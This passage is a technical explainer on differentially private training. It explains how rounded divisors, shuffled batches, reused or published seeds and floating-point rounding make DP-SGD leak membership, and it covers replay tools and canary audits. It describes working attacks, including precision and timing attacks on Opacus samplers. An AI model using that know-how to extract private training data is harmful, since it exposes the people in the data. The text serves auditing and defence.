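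An observer can measure the effect of the divisor K on the noise. The noise in each weight has standard deviation σC/K, and a million weights give a million samples, enough to estimate that standard deviation to within about 0.07 per cent. Changing K from 1,000 to 999 changes it by 0.1 per cent. If removing a record turns K into K − 1, the change in noise adds about d/K² nats of KL divergence per step for a model with d weights. If the divisor is an unrounded qn, removing a record changes it by only 1 part in n, so the addition is about d/n².

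In the running example, with 100,000 records and a model of a million weights, an unrounded divisor adds 0.0001 nats per step, or 1 nat over the run. This raises the information the run reveals about whether a record was present from about a quarter of a bit to nearly half a bit. With a billion weights, the divisor adds 1,000 nats, and the record's presence is no longer secret. Hiding the batches doesn't help much. In the million-weight model, the other records' gradients span at most 99,999 directions, so an observer who knows those records can ignore these directions and measure the noise in the remaining 900,000 or so.

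Rounding qn down removes the problem for most dataset sizes but makes it far worse for a few, including the one in the running example. With 100,000 records qn is exactly 1,000, but with 99,999 it rounds down to 999, and a single step of a million-weight model leaks about 1 nat.

All of this concerns presence. If the dataset's size is public and the secret is what the record contains, qn is the same whatever the content, and the limit of 1.2 bits survives. Dividing by the actual batch size is more dangerous for content. The accountant's proof lets the observer know which other records are in the batch, so an observer who can also read off the batch size knows whether the target was there. For a very large model the provable limit then climbs from 1.2 bits towards the 72 bits that apply when batch membership is visible. (Someone who doesn't know the rest of the batch learns much less, since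 the batch size varies by about 31 from step to step anyway.)

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* also reports audits of four published training methods, three of them built on Opacus. All four leaked more in one step than the standard accounting allows. The tests used neighbouring datasets of four and five records, a noise multiplier of 10 and 10,000 trials each, because the computation needed for an audit grows quickly with the size of the dataset. With so few records the divisor changes by a fifth, so these audits show that the fault exists but not how much it matters in practice. For full-sized datasets the paper relies on calculation. At 60,000 records, the guarantee it can prove for methods that divide by qn is still noticeably weaker than the one claimed, while the guarantee for the method that divides by the actual batch size is close to the one claimed.

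Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) had already encountered the rounded divisor in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. On a small dataset, they measured an ε of about 2.5 where Opacus's accountant reported 1.2. They found no gap on large datasets, as one would expect if the ones they tried did not sit on a boundary. An easy fix is to use the Opacus setting that sums the gradients without averaging them, and to fold a constant chosen in advance into the learning rate.

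### Shuffled batches reported as random ones

The accountant's proof covers only batches drawn by independent random sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* states that most implementations instead shuffle the dataset once per epoch (one pass over the data) and cut it into batches of equal size, but report privacy figures for random sampling. Shuffling is faster for data that don't fit in memory, and it avoids batches of varying size, which standard software handles badly.

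Random sampling and shuffling differ in how strongly a batch with no trace of a record suggests that the record is absent from the dataset. Under random sampling at q = 0.01, a record may miss any given batch, so a step that shows no trace of it raises the odds of its absence by a factor of at most 1/0.99. A hundred such steps raise them by a factor of at most 2.7. Under shuffling, the record must be in one of the hundred batches of an epoch. If none of them shows a trace of it, it was probably never in the dataset, and the factor has no upper limit.

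The accountant's proof also fails under shuffling, because an observer who knows which batch each of the other 99,999 records went into can work out which batch holds the remaining one. The only limit still provable this way is the one for visible batches, 72 bits. The real leakage is probably much lower. If the observer learns only the sum of the other gradients in each batch, and the record's gradient always points the same way, the small-q estimate for a shuffled run at σ = 1 is 0.86 nats, the same as for random sampling. The two schemes differ mainly in rare outputs, which affect ε at a small δ more than they affect an average. This estimate covers only one kind of gradient, so the hospital can't publish it as a limit.

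The January 2026 paper proves how little noise is too little. For one epoch of M shuffled batches, at least one of these must hold:

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt 8}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right).$$

Here κ is the largest distance between the attacker's curve of achievable error rates and the line for pure guessing. An attacker who starts at even odds can be right with probability ½ + κ/√2. With the running example's 100 batches per epoch, a trainer who sets σ below 0.33 lets the attacker guess membership correctly at least 72 per cent of the time after a single epoch. Splitting the epoch into a million batches lowers the threshold only to 0.19. The same restriction applies to random sampling, up to a constant factor.

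At σ = 1 the running example is well above the threshold, so the result doesn't show that its privacy is poor. It does show that making batches ever smaller can't hide a record if the noise goes to zero. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy a lot. Newer schemes, such as assigning each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, keep batches easy to build and give privacy figures close to those for random sampling. Someone who has already trained on shuffled batches needs an accountant written for shuffling.

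### Seeds and floating-point noise

Computers produce noise by expanding a short random seed. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) notes that a seed can be as short as 128 bits, and that virtually all implementations therefore satisfy only a computational form of differential privacy. The noise for a million weights is a fixed function of those 128 bits, so someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed, subtract the noise each one produces and keep the remainder that looks like a gradient. Mutual information takes no account of computing time, so the limit of 1.2 bits is, strictly speaking, false for every real run. It holds only for observers who cannot tell the generator's output from true randomness.

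Using pseudorandom noise is only a technicality if the generator is cryptographically secure and the seed is secret. If a published training script sets the seed to 42, anyone can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Reusing a seed between steps is nearly as bad, because it lets an observer cancel the noise. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites a correction to JAX, Google's numerical library, for reusing random keys in differential privacy code. A trainer can test for both faults in minutes by setting all gradients to zero, then running one step twice and two successive steps once. Any repeated noise vector indicates a fault.

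Rounding is harder to see. A standard double-precision number between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ is always a multiple of 2ᵏ⁻⁵², so small numbers carry finer digits than large ones. Suppose a program adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 1 and publishes 0.3 followed by many more digits. If the count was 0, the output is the noise itself, which can be any multiple of 2⁻⁵⁴ in that range. If the count was 1, the noise was about −0.7, so both the noise and the output are multiples of 2⁻⁵³. An output that is not a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ must therefore have come from a count of 0. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) reports that three libraries had flaws of this kind, and that with Laplace noise of scale 1 about a quarter of the outputs revealed the input. Such outputs make the KL divergence infinite in one direction, so no finite limit from the accountant holds.

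*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise and DP-SGD. Common samplers turn two uniform random numbers into two normal ones, and some pairs of floating-point numbers can never come out. The attacker subtracts each candidate gradient from the noisy gradient and checks whether the sampler could have produced the remainder, treating the values for two neighbouring weights as a pair. Against Opacus, the attack identified whether a batch contained a given record with up to 92.56 per cent success. Opacus's developers proposed a fix after the disclosure. The attack needs the noisy gradients at full precision. The privacy proof assumes the observer has them, and a server in federated learning may have them in practice.

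*Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) describes another attack on Gaussian noise and a safer way to draw it, which extends to the half-precision numbers common in machine learning. Adding whole-number noise and publishing whole numbers also removes the rounding artefacts. But according to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026), this can use a lot of randomness, and many DP-SGD analyses are specific to Gaussian noise and would need redoing. It can also leak information through timing. Jin and colleagues found that samplers for whole-number noise take longer to draw larger noise, and used the timings to recover the secret behind a noisy sum up to 99.65 per cent of the time.

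### Replaying the program on a neighbouring dataset

Cebere and colleagues built a tool that looks for such faults. It runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding routine. Then it runs the code on a neighbouring dataset, using the recorded outputs in place of new ones. Any variable computed only from the noisy outputs must be identical in both runs, so a variable that differs has received data by some other route. The tool also measures the distance between the two runs' inputs to each noise routine and compares it with the sensitivity declared in the code. In the running example, removing one record would change the divisor from 1,000 to 999, and preprocessing that subtracts an average image would shift the gradient sum by more than C.

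The first version of the method assumes that the noise routines are correct. A second version drops this assumption and tests each routine separately with repeated samples, which takes far fewer runs than testing the whole pipeline. The researchers applied their tools to 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 violations. A replay covers only the pairs of datasets someone chooses to test, so a trainer should include dataset sizes where qn is a whole number.

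### An audit as a message in coin flips

An auditor attacks the trained model without inspecting the code. The auditor creates test records, often called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it joins the training set, then trains the model and tries to guess the coin flips from it. Xiang and colleagues describe this as sending a message, where the coin flips are the bits, training is the noisy channel and the membership attack is the decoder.

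Let B be one coin, B̂ the guess, Y what the attacker sees and w the probability that a guess is wrong. Then

$$1-h(w) \;\le\; I(B;\hat B) \;\le\; I(B;Y\mid\text{the other coins}).$$

The first inequality is Fano's for a secret with two values. The second follows from the data processing inequality and the independence of the coins. Together they turn an error rate into a lower bound on leakage, and a privacy guarantee into a lower bound on the error rate. At a pure ε of 1, for example, a yes/no secret can leak at most 0.160 bits, so the error rate must be at least 26.9 per cent.

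Suppose the attacker guesses 1,000 coin flips and gets 800 right. With 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate is at least 77.8 per cent, provided the guesses are independent. The training run therefore leaks at least 0.24 bits about whether a test record was present. Since e^ε/(1 + e^ε) must be at least 0.778, ε is at least 1.25.

Audits of this kind used to need a separate training run for each of hundreds or thousands of coins. Steinke and colleagues flip all the coins at once and train a single model. They score each test record, guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest. Their theorem says that, apart from a small term in δ, the number of correct guesses is no larger than if each were right independently with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Randomised response is again the worst case. The proof reveals the coins one at a time and shows that,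 even given the model and all the earlier coins, the next guess is right with at most this probability, so the bound holds even if the guesses depend on each other.

One training run of a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 gave an empirical lower bound on ε of 1.8 for an attacker who sees every step. Including the test records reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The lower bound has 95 per cent confidence, which means that an algorithm whose true ε was below 1.8 would produce a bound that high at most one time in twenty.

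### Why the bound is often loose

Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 comes from summarising a whole distribution of privacy loss as one pair of ε and δ, so the gap doesn't mean that the proof is loose by a factor of two. In the running example, ε is about 6, which by itself would allow an attacker to guess about e⁶/(1 + e⁶), or 99.8 per cent, of the coins correctly. A test based on that limit would flag almost no result. But the run behaves like two normal distributions 1.31 apart, and the best attacker who guesses every coin is right only about 74 per cent of the time. The 800 correct guesses out of 1,000 would therefore expose a fault in that program, although the lower bound on ε that they give, 1.25, is far below 6.

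Xiang and colleagues base their audit on the full curve of error rates. For plain Gaussian noise, their bound nearly reached the true value, while the bound from Steinke and colleagues' method did not, even after tuning. For randomised response and Laplace noise, Xiang's method needed about a tenth as many coins as Steinke's for the same result. On DP-SGD with CIFAR-10, it also gave higher lower bounds, most clearly with 1,000 test records, though neither method reached the theoretical value even with 10,000.

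The audit was also run on a published variant of DP-SGD that divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping instead of after. Each record can then change the result by up to the clipping norm C, but the noise is scaled for a change of only C divided by the batch size. With batches of 1,000, a nominal noise multiplier of 1 would effectively be 0.001. The audit detected the error at every claimed privacy level, while the older method detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

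### When one run is too few

Adding more test records does not always buy more evidence. An audit estimates how much randomness the algorithm injects, and for that it needs many independent draws of the randomness. If the hospital publishes one noisy count, it has drawn one random number. It could plant 1,000 fictitious patients, but every guess about them would rest on the same number, and only repeating the release would help. (For a count this is cheap.)

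Training a large model draws fresh noise for every weight at every step, so one run can be enough. Xiang and colleagues give each test record an artificial gradient that is nonzero in a single weight of its own, so the guess for one coin doesn't depend on the others. If test records share weights, they interfere, because the attacker can't tell whether a large value comes from one record or another. In the inequality above, interference makes I(B; B̂) strictly smaller than the information available to someone who knows the other coins, so the audit understates the leakage. Interference also makes the error rate vary more from run to run. The confidence interval of Xiang and colleagues requires guesses without interference, but the theorem of Steinke and colleagues remains valid with it. This matters when the test records are ordinary images or sentences, which always share weights.

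The number of guesses also limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. If the attacker makes 100 guesses and all are right, the rule based on e^ε/(1 + e^ε) gives only ε ≥ 3.5 at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 guesses, all right, it gives ε ≥ 5.8. An auditor using that rule with 1,000 test records therefore couldn't contradict the running example's ε of 6, even if the program had added no noise.

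### What a failed attack shows

Suppose the attacker gets 520 of 1,000 coins right. At 95 per cent confidence the true success rate is at most about 54.6 per cent, so each guess carries no more than 0.006 bits about its coin. This limit applies only to one attack with one kind of access, and the model may still contain much more information about the coins than the attack extracted. The attacker may not have known which records shared a batch with the canary, or the canaries may have produced gradients shorter than C, while some real patient's record produces one at least that long.

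Such a test would also miss several of the faults above. A membership attack based on the model's loss ignores the last digits of the weights, where rounding reveals the input, and doesn't try to regenerate the noise from a guessed seed. If the auditor's dataset has 100,050 records, the rounded divisor is the same with and without any one canary, and the fault appears only when someone retrains on 100,000 records. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) notes that statistical tests can detect violations effectively but cannot prove that a mechanism is private for all inputs.

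A failed attack is still useful evidence against gross errors. If the same attack gets nearly every coin right on a copy of the program with the noise switched off, then 520 out of 1,000 shows that the noise is there and roughly large enough to defeat that attack. Without this comparison, the auditor can't tell whether the model is private or the attack is weak. Even with it, the 0.006 bits can't replace the limit of 1.2 bits, because only the limit covers attacks that nobody has tried.
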